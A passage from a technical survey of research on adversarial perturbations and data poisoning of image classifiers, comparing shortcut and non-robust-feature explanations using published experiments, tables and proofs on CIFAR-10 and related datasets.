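| Autoregressive noise | 39.58% | 13.77% | 13.03% | 58.73% |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | 100% | 7.96% | 14.74% | 69.99% |

For the random and synthetic noise, removal restored nearly all the accuracy that the operation allows. Those poisons are little more than linear shortcuts. As expected, removal did not help with autoregressive noise.

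Surprisingly, a linear classifier fits the perturbations from adversarial poisoning perfectly, yet removing ten linear directions recovered less than seven points. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to a difference in training data. The classifier in the first column trains on perturbations alone, but the one used to compute $Q$ trains on whole images, where the picture is much stronger than the noise. The second classifier finds a pattern that is identical across a class but misses one that varies from image to image. The failure shows that the cue is hard to find with a linear method when the picture is present, as it always is in the victim's training data, but it doesn't prove that adversarial poison has no linear cue.

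The last column concerns another part of the shortcut explanation, the idea that the victim learns only shortcuts. Six of the eleven poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested left features at least ten points more useful than random ones. The useful features formed early and then deteriorated with autoregressive noise and per-class random noise, but kept improving to the end with NTGA and adversarial poisoning. Features were least useful with the poisons built on error-minimising noise, and the per-class version scored 34.09%, slightly worse than an untrained network.

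### Learning speed and early stopping

If victims learn useful features before they come to rely on the shortcuts, a user might defend against the poison by stopping training early. In their 2022 experiments on learning speed, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisons and recorded its final and peak clean accuracy. The peak is the most that early stopping can recover. They measured learning speed by the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5.

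They also measured transfer for the adversarial attacks and one kind of random noise. Transfer here is the share of perturbed images that a network trained on clean data misclassified, averaged over four such networks.

| Poison | Transfer | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 17.34% | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 80.26% | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| PGD, 250 steps | 91.70% | 57.30% | 8.15% |
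| Colour, shape and pixel attack, 100 steps | 91.13% | 80.31% | 80.00% |
| Random noise, one pixel-level pattern per class | 12.14% | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Random noise, four coloured regions per class | not measured | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | not measured | 33.77% | 32.83% |

A poison's speed is related to peak accuracy but much less to final accuracy. Both kinds of random noise end near 11.5%, but the network learns the four large regions almost at once and never exceeds 24.51% on clean images, while with the pixel-level pattern it reaches 66.58% before accuracy falls. The 250-step adversarial poison has the lowest final accuracy in the table, but it works slowly, and a user who stops training at the right moment gets 57.30%. Finding that moment takes some clean, labelled images, and the result is still far below the roughly 94% that clean training gives. Error-minimising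 noise lowers accuracy earlier and keeps it low throughout training, which is why Sandoval-Segura and colleagues caution against using error-maximising noise to protect data.

The combined colour, shape and pixel attack is the clearest case of a strong attack that makes weak poison. It changes an image's colours by a common rule, bends its shapes slightly and runs PGD on its pixels. It fooled networks about as often as 250-step PGD did, but a network trained on its images still reached 80% accuracy. The per-class random noise rarely fooled networks but made a strong poison.

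However, the mismatch appears only when comparing different kinds of attack. Among the three PGD poisons, more steps led to more transfer and lower final accuracy. The one exception was peak accuracy, which was lower with 100 steps than with 250.

Even the ten-step attack left the network more than 30 points worse by the end of training, so the small number of steps can't fully explain why Huang and colleagues saw no harm from 20-step attacks. However, the attacks also differ in that the ten-step one was class-targeted.

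### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

The shortcut explanation remained the leading one, but it deals with classification labels, and images are also used for other tasks. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, tested poisoned images on Taskonomy, a dataset with several tasks for the same images. Networks trained on the poisoned images still did well at tasks such as dividing an image into regions. This makes sense if the noise carries a cue for the class label, because that cue doesn't help with estimating depth or finding edges, so the network has to use the image itself.

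Ye and colleagues looked for a cause in the loss landscape, the training loss viewed as a function of the network's parameters. If the landscape is flat around the current parameters, a training step changes the loss very little. They measured the steepness for each layer $l$ as the largest change in the loss that a small change $v$ to that layer's parameters can produce:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\ \left|L(\theta_l+v) - L(\theta_l)\right|$$

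Networks trained on most of the poisons had low values in most layers, and the values fell further during training. Ye and colleagues take this flatness as the reason the data are unlearnable. It could just as well result from the network fitting an easy cue by a wide margin. After that, small changes to the network's parameters won't alter the training loss much, whatever caused it to pick that cue.

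Adversarial poisoning was the exception, causing a large drop in test accuracy without the flat landscape. Ye and colleagues class it as conventional poisoning rather than true unlearnability. This distinction is consistent with the last-layer test, in which the network trained on adversarial poison kept learning useful features.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, reject linear separability as a general explanation, partly because linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still classify over 30% of clean images correctly, while deep networks fall to around 10%. If the shortcut were linear, a linear classifier should learn it too. They also describe the separability of adversarial and autoregressive poison as poor, close to that of clean data. For adversarial poison, this conflicts with the 91.5% and 100% that Yu and colleagues measured. Both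 could be right if the poor separability is that of perturbed images and the high separability is that of perturbations alone, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that adding the images back destroys the separability.

Their alternative is mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

$$I(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(A,B)}{p(A)\,p(B)}\right]$$

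The mutual information between $A$ and $B$ is zero when they are independent, where $A$ is the list of features that a network computes from a clean image and $B$ is the list that it computes from the poisoned version. Mutual information is difficult to estimate for hundreds of features, so Zhu and colleagues reduced the features to one dimension at a time and checked the trend with several estimators. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.712 with clean data, 0.675 with random noise, 0.640 with error-minimising noise, 0.587 with adversarial poisoning and 0.562 with autoregressive noise. They then designed a poison to lower the mutual information. It makes the features of images in one class as similar as possible, which lowers an upper bound that they prove for the mutual information. With this poison, the estimate fell to 0.497 and the accuracy to 9.95%.

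Across all ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy is 0.78. The ten include plain random noise at one extreme and the poison designed to lower mutual information at the other. Without those two, the correlation is 0.57 for the eight attacks the theory was meant to explain, and eight points are too few to settle much. Also, if a network relies on the perturbation, its features will change a lot when the perturbation is removed. Low mutual information may then show only that the network uses the noise, without explaining why it relies on the noise rather than the picture.

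The linear account still produces working ideas, though. Liu and colleagues build perturbations using only a linear classifier without constant terms. They train it on the clean images and then run a procedure like PGD against it, with the aim that a deep network should ignore the content of the picture and learn a linear map from perturbation to label. For a linear classifier with one weight pattern $w_k$ per class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

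$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y$$

Every such gradient is a mixture of the same ten patterns, so perturbations computed from these gradients will tend to be similar within a class. This simple method produces the regularity that Yu and colleagues found in perturbations made with deep networks.

### How far the two accounts conflict

A pattern can be a natural feature of one class and a shortcut for another. When an attack adds frog patterns to all the cat images in the training set, those patterns are a shortcut because they predict the label "cat" during training but not on clean images. So "the network takes a shortcut" and "the network learns features of the wrong class" can both be true of adversarial poisoning. The shortcut account addresses why the network uses the perturbation at all, and the feature account addresses how the network then handles clean images.

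Clean images contain no coloured patches or autoregressive noise, so a network that relies on them ends up with accuracy near chance or somewhat above it. Relying on natural features of another class can push accuracy below chance. Of the eleven poisons that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained on, only adversarial poisoning took accuracy below 10%. The shortcut explanation alone doesn't predict this result, the cats-for-frogs errors or the recovery after relabelling.

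The feature account fails as a general theory of poisoning, however. The synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues contains no natural features, yet it is an effective poison. The combined colour, shape and pixel attack moves images into wrong classes as reliably as PGD does, but it hardly works as a poison. The effective poisons all contain a cue that correlates with the label and that a convolutional network can learn easily. Adversarial perturbations supply such a cue when the attack runs for long enough, and their cue also happens to be predictive in clean images.

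It is less certain how much of the damage from adversarial poisoning depends on that meaning. Poison made with an adversarially trained network may be weak because it lacks non-robust features, or because its perturbations are less regular within each class. Fitting a linear classifier to these perturbations, as Yu and colleagues did with those of ordinary adversarial poison, would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the classifier's accuracy were close to 100%, a lack of regularity couldn't explain the weakness.

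## Proofs that networks can learn from perturbations

Nobody can work out by hand what a deep network learns from a perturbation, but researchers can prove what simpler classifiers learn. Even a linear classifier shows both main effects. It learns the correct classes from relabelled adversarial images, while adversarial images that keep their original labels turn its decision boundary in the wrong direction.

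### An illustration with a linear classifier

This example is an illustration, not a published result, and a reader can check every step. The two classes have the labels $+1$ and $-1$, and each input $x_n$ is an image minus the average image. Training consists of one averaging step:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

The classifier answers $+1$ for a new input $z$ if the inner product $\langle w, z\rangle$ is positive, and $-1$ otherwise. An attacker wants the answer $t_n$ for image $x_n$ and may move the image a distance $\epsilon$. The best move is straight along $w$ or straight against it, to $x_n + \epsilon\, t_n w/\|w\|$. A second classifier trains on the perturbed images by the same rule, with labels $s_n$:

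$$w' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n x_n\ +\ \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n t_n\right)\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

Suppose the targets are random and also serve as the labels, so $s_n = t_n$. Then every product $s_n t_n$ is 1, and the perturbations add up to a vector of length $\epsilon$ in the direction of $w$. The images enter the sum with random signs and average out, so the second classifier recovers the direction of $w$.

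Now suppose that each image keeps its original label and the attack aims at the other class, so $s_n = y_n$ and $t_n = -y_n$. Every product is $-1$, and the formula becomes

$$w' = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\right) w$$

The new classifier points the wrong way as soon as $\epsilon$ exceeds the length of $w$.

In the earlier example of a non-robust feature, each image has 3,072 colour values, each shifted up or down by 0.005 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10,000 training images, each entry of $w$ is about 0.005, and the length of $w$ is about 0.28. As before, accuracy on new images is 99.7%, and an attack of length 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009.

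- With random targets as labels, the perturbations contribute about 0.009 to each weight, and the images contribute random errors of about 0.001. The second classifier again gets about 99.7% right.
- With the original labels, each weight becomes about $0.005 - 0.009 = -0.004$. The second classifier gives the opposite answer to the first on every input, so its accuracy is 0.3%.
- With the original labels and an attack of length 0.2, the result is about $0.3w$. Only the direction of the weights matters for the answers, so the poison does no harm at all.

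With two classes and fixed targets, the relabelled data contain the same perturbed images as the poison, but with every label reversed. The learned weights are therefore the negative of the poisoned ones, so the relabelled data produce a good classifier exactly when the poison produces a bad one.

The illustration leaves out most of what makes the real experiments interesting. It has only one useful direction, so no visible shape competes with a faint pattern. Every perturbation is the same vector or its negative, whereas a deep network's perturbations differ from image to image. Accuracy also drops from 99.7% to 0.3% at one budget, while the accuracy of real networks takes many values in between. Results from such simple models may not carry over to real data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach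 perfect test accuracy on Gaussian data even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, but reports that this does not hold on CIFAR-10.

### Networks trained on nearly orthogonal images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of the relabelling result for a network with one hidden layer. The network uses leaky ReLU activations, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the hidden layer, using gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) for infinite time.

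The strongest assumption concerns the training images, which must be nearly orthogonal. If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest image, every pair must satisfy

$$|\langle x_n, x_k\rangle| \le \frac{\gamma^3 R_{\min}^4}{3N R_{\max}^2}$$

Under these conditions, a theorem that Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 gives the trained network a linear decision boundary. Its answer for an input $z$ is the sign of

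$$f^{\text{bdy}}(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n y_n\langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where each $\lambda_n$ is positive and lies between known bounds. This is the classifier of the illustration, except that some images may count more than others.

The rest of the proof follows the same path as the illustration. Kumano and colleagues attack the linear boundary instead of the network itself, so each perturbation points along $q = \sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k$ or against it. A single perturbation is therefore a blend of all the training images, each with its correct sign. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the perturbed images are still nearly orthogonal, and the theorem of Frei and colleagues also applies to the second network. With target labels $t_n$ and new weights $\lambda'_n$, the second boundary is

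$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\ +\ \epsilon\,\frac{f^{\text{bdy}}(z)}{\|q\|}$$

The first term comes from the mislabelled images. The second comes from the perturbations and always has the same sign as the clean network's output.

With random targets, the first term mostly cancels. For an input that correlates weakly with all the training images, it is of order $d/N$ at most, where $d$ is the number of colour values, while the second term is of order $d/\sqrt{N}$. The second term, which comes from the perturbations, therefore dominates when $N$ is large. The proof also assumes that the terms of $f^{\text{bdy}}(z)$ don't largely cancel each other, which roughly means that the clean network classifies the input confidently.

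The exceptions are inputs that correlate strongly with a few training images and hardly at all with the rest. One example is a training image itself. The second network trained on a nearly identical image with a random label, and what it learned from that image can outweigh what it learned from the perturbations. Test sets seldom contain near-copies of training images, so Kumano and colleagues expect few exceptions in practice.

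### Perturbations on noise and on a few pixels

A picture of a frog labeled "horse" might have a horse in the background, and a network could learn from that instead of the perturbation. To rule this out, Kumano and colleagues also considered perturbations added to uniform random noise. In this case the exceptions disappear, and the second network agrees with the first on any given input with a probability of at least 99.99%. The result holds when the number of noise images is large, no smaller than the number of original images, and less than $\sqrt{d}$. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt{d}$ is only about 55.

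They tested this with artificial data. The "natural" training set was 1,000 points of random noise, each with 10,000 values and a random label. They trained one network on it, added that network's perturbations to 10,000 new noise points, and trained a second network on those. The second network classified 99% of the original points correctly without having seen any of them. Without the perturbations, accuracy was 50%. With the perturbations but smaller inputs, accuracy was 80% for 1,000 values and 63% for 100.

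The theory also covers attacks that can change only some pixels, but by any amount. The perturbation is then the same blend of training images, restricted to the pixels where the blend is strongest. The growth argument works when the attacker can change a fixed share of the image, so the number of pixels the attacker can change must grow with the size of the image.

For real images, Kumano and colleagues used deeper networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The few-pixel attack could change 10 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, 35 of 784 in Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 150 of 1,024 in CIFAR-10.

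| Training data | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ attack on images, random targets | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| $L_2$ attack on images, fixed targets | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| Few-pixel attack on images, random targets | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| Few-pixel attack on images, fixed targets | 0.71% | 1.31% | 16.8% |
| $L_2$ attack on noise | 27.9% | 30.2% | 10.2% |
| Few-pixel attack on noise | 33.2% | 26.2% | 9.87% |

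Chance accuracy is 10% in every column. The few-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 gives the clearest support, because 54.9% is far above chance, though leakage of robust features could account for some of it. With fixed targets, the same attack left MNIST networks at 0.71% accuracy, so they must have learned the visible digits with their shifted labels. Networks trained on perturbed noise learned something about digits and clothes but nothing about CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for a network to find features in it that also work on photographs.

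### Wide networks and any data

Later the same year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed the orthogonality assumption. The network again has one hidden layer, now with biases and either an ordinary or a leaky ReLU. Training may stop at any time, and the attack is a single ordinary gradient step of any length. The proof instead requires the hidden layer to be very wide.

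Width helps because it makes training "lazy". Each of the $m$ hidden neurons contributes so little to the output that training hardly has to change that neuron's weights. An input that activates a neuron before training will therefore almost always activate it afterwards. If the pattern of active neurons stays fixed, the network's output is a linear function of the weights that training changes, and the effect of each training image on those weights is easy to write down.

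The simplest case uses the loss $-y f(x)$, which pulls equally hard on every image, as the averaging rule in the illustration does. After training for a time $T$, the perturbation of image $x_n$ is parallel to

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k\ +\ \xi_n$$

The remainder $\xi_n$ comes from the random starting weights and the few neurons that switch. Its size stays bounded apart from logarithmic factors, while the main term can grow with the training time and the input dimension. The factor $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ measures how similarly the untrained network responds to two images. For an ordinary ReLU, it is the probability that a random neuron is active for both. If $\Phi$ were the same for every pair, the sum would be a multiple of $w$ from the illustration.

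The same calculation for the second network, trained with random target labels, gives the leading terms of both networks' outputs for a new input $z$:

$$\hat f(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n y_n\Phi(x_n,z)\langle x_n,z\rangle$$

$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_n\Phi(x_n^{adv},z)\sum_k y_k\Phi(x_n,x_k)\langle x_k,z\rangle$$

The second expression contains the original labels $y_k$, which reach the second network only through the perturbations. By the theorem, the two networks give the same answer for $z$, with high probability, if $\hat f(z)$ and $\hat g(z)$ have the same sign and are both far enough from zero.

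The distance from zero grows in proportion to $d$, so high-dimensional inputs make agreement easier. A larger training set helps too, because the contribution of the mislabelled images shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. More training time and larger perturbations help only up to a point.

In the main experiment, each input had 100 values with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other. The second network trained on the perturbations alone, each of length only 0.01. Its accuracy on the clean inputs rose with the number of values per input and became steadier as the hidden layer grew. About 100 neurons were enough, although the theorem's bound on the width grows with the square of the input dimension, and that square alone is 10,000 here, before the bound's other factors. The image tests used easy pairs of classes: digits 1 and 2 from MNIST, and T-shirts and ankle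 boots from Fashion-MNIST.

"Any data" needs some care. The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution, but the sign condition puts demands on the data instead. Kumano and colleagues derive a simpler condition that guarantees it, which for an ordinary ReLU is

$$\frac{\left|\sum_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle\right|}{\max_{x}\sum_n\lambda(x_n,x)\,|\langle x_n,z\rangle|} > 1$$

where $x$ ranges over the training images and $z$, and $\lambda$ is a different quantity from the earlier weights and always lies between 0.34 and 1. Colour values from 0 to 1 make every inner product positive, so with equally large classes the numerator mostly cancels. If images of the right class had inner products with $z$ of 1.1 on average and the others 1.0, the left side would be at most 0.14. The two signs may still agree in such cases, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

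### The second network copies the first

Both theorems establish that the two networks' predictions agree, which doesn't imply that either network is accurate. Kumano and colleagues state that they consider only whether the second network reproduces the first's predictions, not whether the first classifies its data correctly.

A non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues has to predict the class of new images, but a "class feature" in these proofs is a blend of the training images, and it counts as one even if the labels are meaningless. The 1,000 noise points in the artificial data had random labels, so no pattern in them could predict the label of a new point. The second network still learned the labels from the perturbations.

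The theorems are therefore equally consistent with the feature account and with Wallace's description, in which the second network learns from the first network's errors. They explain how information about the clean data can pass through images that all look mislabelled. That information is useful on test images only if the first network has already learned something that generalises, which depends on the data and which the proofs do not establish.

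### How far the assumptions are from CIFAR-10

| | Orthogonal-data theorem | Wide-network theorem | CIFAR-10 poison of Fowl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim network | One hidden layer, no biases | One very wide hidden layer | ResNet-18 |
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Training data | Nearly orthogonal | Any | 50,000 photographs |
| Attack | One step against a linear boundary | One gradient step | 250 steps of PGD |
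| Budget | Shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Any | 8/255 per colour value |
| Training label | The attack's target | The attack's target | The original label |

CIFAR-10 can't satisfy the orthogonality condition. The condition keeps the inner products so small that no training image can be a weighted sum of the others. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, this is possible for at most 3,072 images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The proof's limit on perturbation size also shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$, which is about 224 for CIFAR-10, while real attacks allow the same perturbation size regardless of the number of images.

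The conditions are probably much stricter than they need to be. In the artificial dataset of 1,000 noise points, a typical inner product is about 1% of a point's squared length, but the inequality allows at most 0.03%. The second network still classified 99% of the points correctly.

The wide-network theorem is closer to practice in its data, attack and perturbation budget, but it assumes lazy training, which describes a ResNet poorly. Lazy networks keep nearly all the features they had at random initialisation, whereas the ResNet-18's features kept improving through training in the experiments on poisoned data. Kumano and colleagues name the shallow network as a limitation for a related reason. Their perturbations contain only blends of raw training images, while attacks on deep networks probably exploit higher-level features. The proofs make the 2019 results less mysterious, but they can't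 predict accuracy on CIFAR-10 or whether a deep network will rely more on a visible cue or an invisible one.

### Poisons that keep their labels

In both papers, the training label is always the attack's target, so neither states a theorem about adversarial poisoning. Their formulas do allow one to work out what would happen, at least for two classes. If each image keeps its label $y_n$ and the attack aims at the other class, the boundary for orthogonal data becomes

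$$\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\ -\ \epsilon\,\frac{f^{\text{bdy}}(z)}{\|q\|}$$

The images now push the network towards the right answer, while the perturbations push it towards the wrong one. If all images count equally, the two terms cancel when $\epsilon$ equals the length of $w$, as in the illustration.

But the proof does not reach that point. For orthogonal images of equal length, the paper's condition on $\epsilon$ keeps it below 1% of the length of $w$. Within that limit, the formula shows only that a tiny poison is harmless. The condition has to work for every choice of targets, so a proof for this choice alone might allow larger perturbations.

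Fixed targets face the same obstacle, since they are the mirror image of the poison. In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues try to avoid it by assuming that a trained network uses only the non-robust part of each image, and they then take the perturbations' contribution to grow as $\sqrt{N}$ while the images' contribution stays bounded. This step looks doubtful because the images contain their own non-robust features, now with consistently wrong labels, so their contribution should grow just as fast. The fixed-target result, which is the strongest experimental evidence for non-robust features, therefore still lacks a convincing proof under these assumptions.

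The wide-network theorem is a better starting point because it doesn't cap $\epsilon$. Its general version allows any choice of targets, including the opposite of each original label, as long as the perturbations are large enough to outweigh the mislabelled images. Reversing all the labels in that opposite-label dataset restores the original ones, which turns the dataset into correctly labelled poison. It also reverses the sign of the leading term in the second network's output. A poisoned network should then predict the opposite class from a clean one wherever the theorem's conditions hold, which would put its accuracy below chance. Kumano and colleagues don't make this argument, and it doesn't extend directly to ten classes, where a label has no single opposite.

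### A different theory from 2025

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies the same phenomena through the network's internal representations rather than extending these theorems. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional layer if their directions are 120° apart. Moving one unit along one direction then reduces each of the other two features by half a unit. An attacker can use this interference to strengthen the target class and weaken the original one with a single perturbation.

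In this theory, correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features, and that arrangement determines which attacks succeed. Networks trained on similar data should then arrange their features similarly, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. The predicted arrangement appeared in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and three other image collections.

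This explanation fits deep networks better than the lazy-training proofs do, and it gives a different reason why perturbations look meaningless to people. A perturbation could work through interference between features that each make sense on their own. The perturbation would still depend on the training data, so a second network trained on such perturbations might learn something useful from them, but showing this would require a separate proof or experiment.

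## Perturbations that fool a model but teach nothing

Standard attacks such as PGD follow the gradient without restricting which patterns they add. A gradient towards "airplane" may make a picture of a dog slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and a new network could learn that association. Nakkiran built an attack that avoids such patterns and still fools its target model. Networks trained on the resulting images learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations, so adversarial perturbations don't have to contain features of the target class, even if PGD's usually do.

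### An attack that spares other networks

Nakkiran trained a target network $f$, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, and then trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting parameters. For an image of class $y$ and a target class $t$, his attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ within the budget that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

Lowering the first term pushes $f$ towards the target class, while lowering the sum keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. If the attack makes the dog bluer, all eleven networks become more likely to predict "airplane", and the sum rises. The attack therefore favours changes that affect $f$ alone.

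He tested transfer on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not one of the ten, and counted a transfer as successful only if that model predicted the target class. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which each perturbed image is labeled as the next class.

| Attack | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | True class after retraining | Shifted class after retraining |
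|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per colour value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Model-specific, 8/255 per colour value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $L_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Model-specific, $L_2$ budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images gave each answer for clean test images. With the model-specific perturbations, the network learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels and almost never gave the true class.

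Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that useful non-robust features are at least partly responsible, so fixing bugs such as overfitting won't eliminate adversarial examples. Nakkiran's results are compatible with that claim, but they refute the broader reading that many people took from the title of the Ilyas paper, that fooling a network requires a pattern that predicts the class.

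Engstrom and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if PGD leaked only a little useful pattern into the images, a retrained network would mostly follow the visible shapes. Theirs mostly followed the perturbations. But Nakkiran's PGD images with a budget of 8/255 gave the opposite result, with 40.4% of answers following the shapes and 23.7% following the perturbations. He ran 10 steps and they ran 100, with a different kind of budget, so the preference for the perturbations seems to depend on the attack.

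The model-specific images are also evidence against the idea that the second network simply copies the first. Nearly all of them carry the label that $f$ gives them, as PGD's images do. If a network could reproduce $f$ just by training on enough images labelled by $f$, both sets should have worked. Ilyas and colleagues made this point in their answer to Wallace, who had described the original experiment as learning from another model's errors. Copying may still play a part, but only when the images have perturbations that other networks can use.

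### Vulnerability without fragile features

Nakkiran also made a dataset that he argues has no fragile predictive patterns. Each image is either all black (every value is −1) or all white (every value is 1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even after an attack changes every value by up to 0.9.

He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each value by 0.01 then flipped the network's answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass over the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability therefore came from memorising wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply between images that are almost the same. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the dataset still matters, because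 the network doesn't become vulnerable without the label noise or the overfitting.

### How common model-specific attacks are

Crawford and colleagues use the name "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that don't add or remove features of the data. To find them, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and average the copies' outputs into a single prediction $\tilde f$. They then compare this prediction for the clean image $x$ and the adversarial image $x_{adv}$:

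$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\ \tilde f(x_{adv})\right)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance, $JS$, measures how far apart two lists of class probabilities are. The divisor $\rho_{y,t}$ is its average value for two clean images, one from the original class $y$ and one from the class $t$ that the attack reaches. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the image with one from class $t$ would, and a score near 0 means that it hardly changes them.

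For example, suppose the copies give a clean dog 90% for "dog" and 10% for "frog", and give a typical frog the reverse. The distance between these two predictions is about 0.61. If a perturbation lowers "dog" to 80% and raises "frog" to 20%, the prediction moves by about 0.10, and the score is 0.16. The highest cut-off that Crawford and colleagues report for a bug is 0.10, so even this modest change is too large to count as a bug.

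They attacked ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and kept only the successful attacks. The table gives the share of these that scored below 0.10.

| Budget per colour value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
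| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

When the perturbation budget is tiny, most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploit quirks of its particular weights. At 8/255, the usual budget for poisoning, almost none do. PGD isn't designed to find features that other networks share, but it does find them when the budget is large enough.

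Sharpness-aware minimisation, the method in the middle column, trains a network to keep a low loss even when its weights change slightly. Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss around a bug has a narrow, steep minimum, so a small random change to the image can undo the attack. The method removed many of the bugs but left the shared features just as fragile. The smallest change that manipulated those features averaged about 3/255 per colour value after either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training.

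Their measure depends on their stated assumption that copies of a network agree because they use the same features of the data. But copies with the same architecture and training method might also share a flaw unrelated to the data, and the measure would count it as a feature. Crawford and colleagues also expect the two kinds of adversarial example to lie on a continuum, so the shares in the table depend on the chosen cutoff.

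### What model-specific perturbations would do as poison

If adversarial poisoning works by teaching the victim patterns that other classes naturally contain, perturbations specific to one model should make weak poison. Clean images don't contain those perturbations, so learning them wouldn't make the victim confuse frogs with cats.

Nakkiran's results allow an estimate of how weak. Renaming every label in his relabelled training set back by one class restores the original labels and turns the set into class-targeted poison. Training doesn't depend on what the classes are called, so the new network would make the same predictions under the new names. The share of clean images that his network put in the shifted class is therefore the accuracy that a poisoned network should have:

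| Poison (inferred from the relabelled experiment) | Clean accuracy, 8/255 per colour value | Clean accuracy, $L_2$ budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40.4% | 27.3% |
| Model-specific | 75.9% | 70.8% |

The prediction holds for both budgets, with a gap of 35 to 44 percentage points. The figures are inferences, because Nakkiran trained networks only on the relabelled images, but the argument implies little error beyond random variation between training runs. Training on the model-specific images with their original labels would test the figures directly. A longer attack would make the test more informative, because making strong poison usually takes far more than the ten steps Nakkiran used.

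However, perturbations that transfer poorly can still poison effectively, as the fixed random patterns per class did. Those patterns gave the victim an easy cue, which model-specific perturbations seem to lack. Model-specific perturbations are also easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to model-specific examples, and the attacked network returned to the original label for 85.7% of them. A victim trained with such changes receives a different, mostly broken version of the perturbation each time.

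Ordinary PGD examples kept their target class 95.1% of the time under the same changes, although the attack hadn't used augmentation. Missing augmentation is therefore less likely to explain why the 20-step noise of Huang and colleagues failed as poison. The comparison is loose because Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps and twice the budget.

### The same features under other ways of learning

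Ilyas and colleagues called a feature useful if it helps to predict labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, consider this too weak a test, because a meaningless backdoor trigger also helps a network predict the label that an attacker has attached to it. In their view, a feature is real only if networks can learn good representations from it in several different ways. Besides ordinary supervised training, they tried three methods that don't use labels:

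- In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden parts of an image.
- In diffusion, it restores images that have been covered with random noise.

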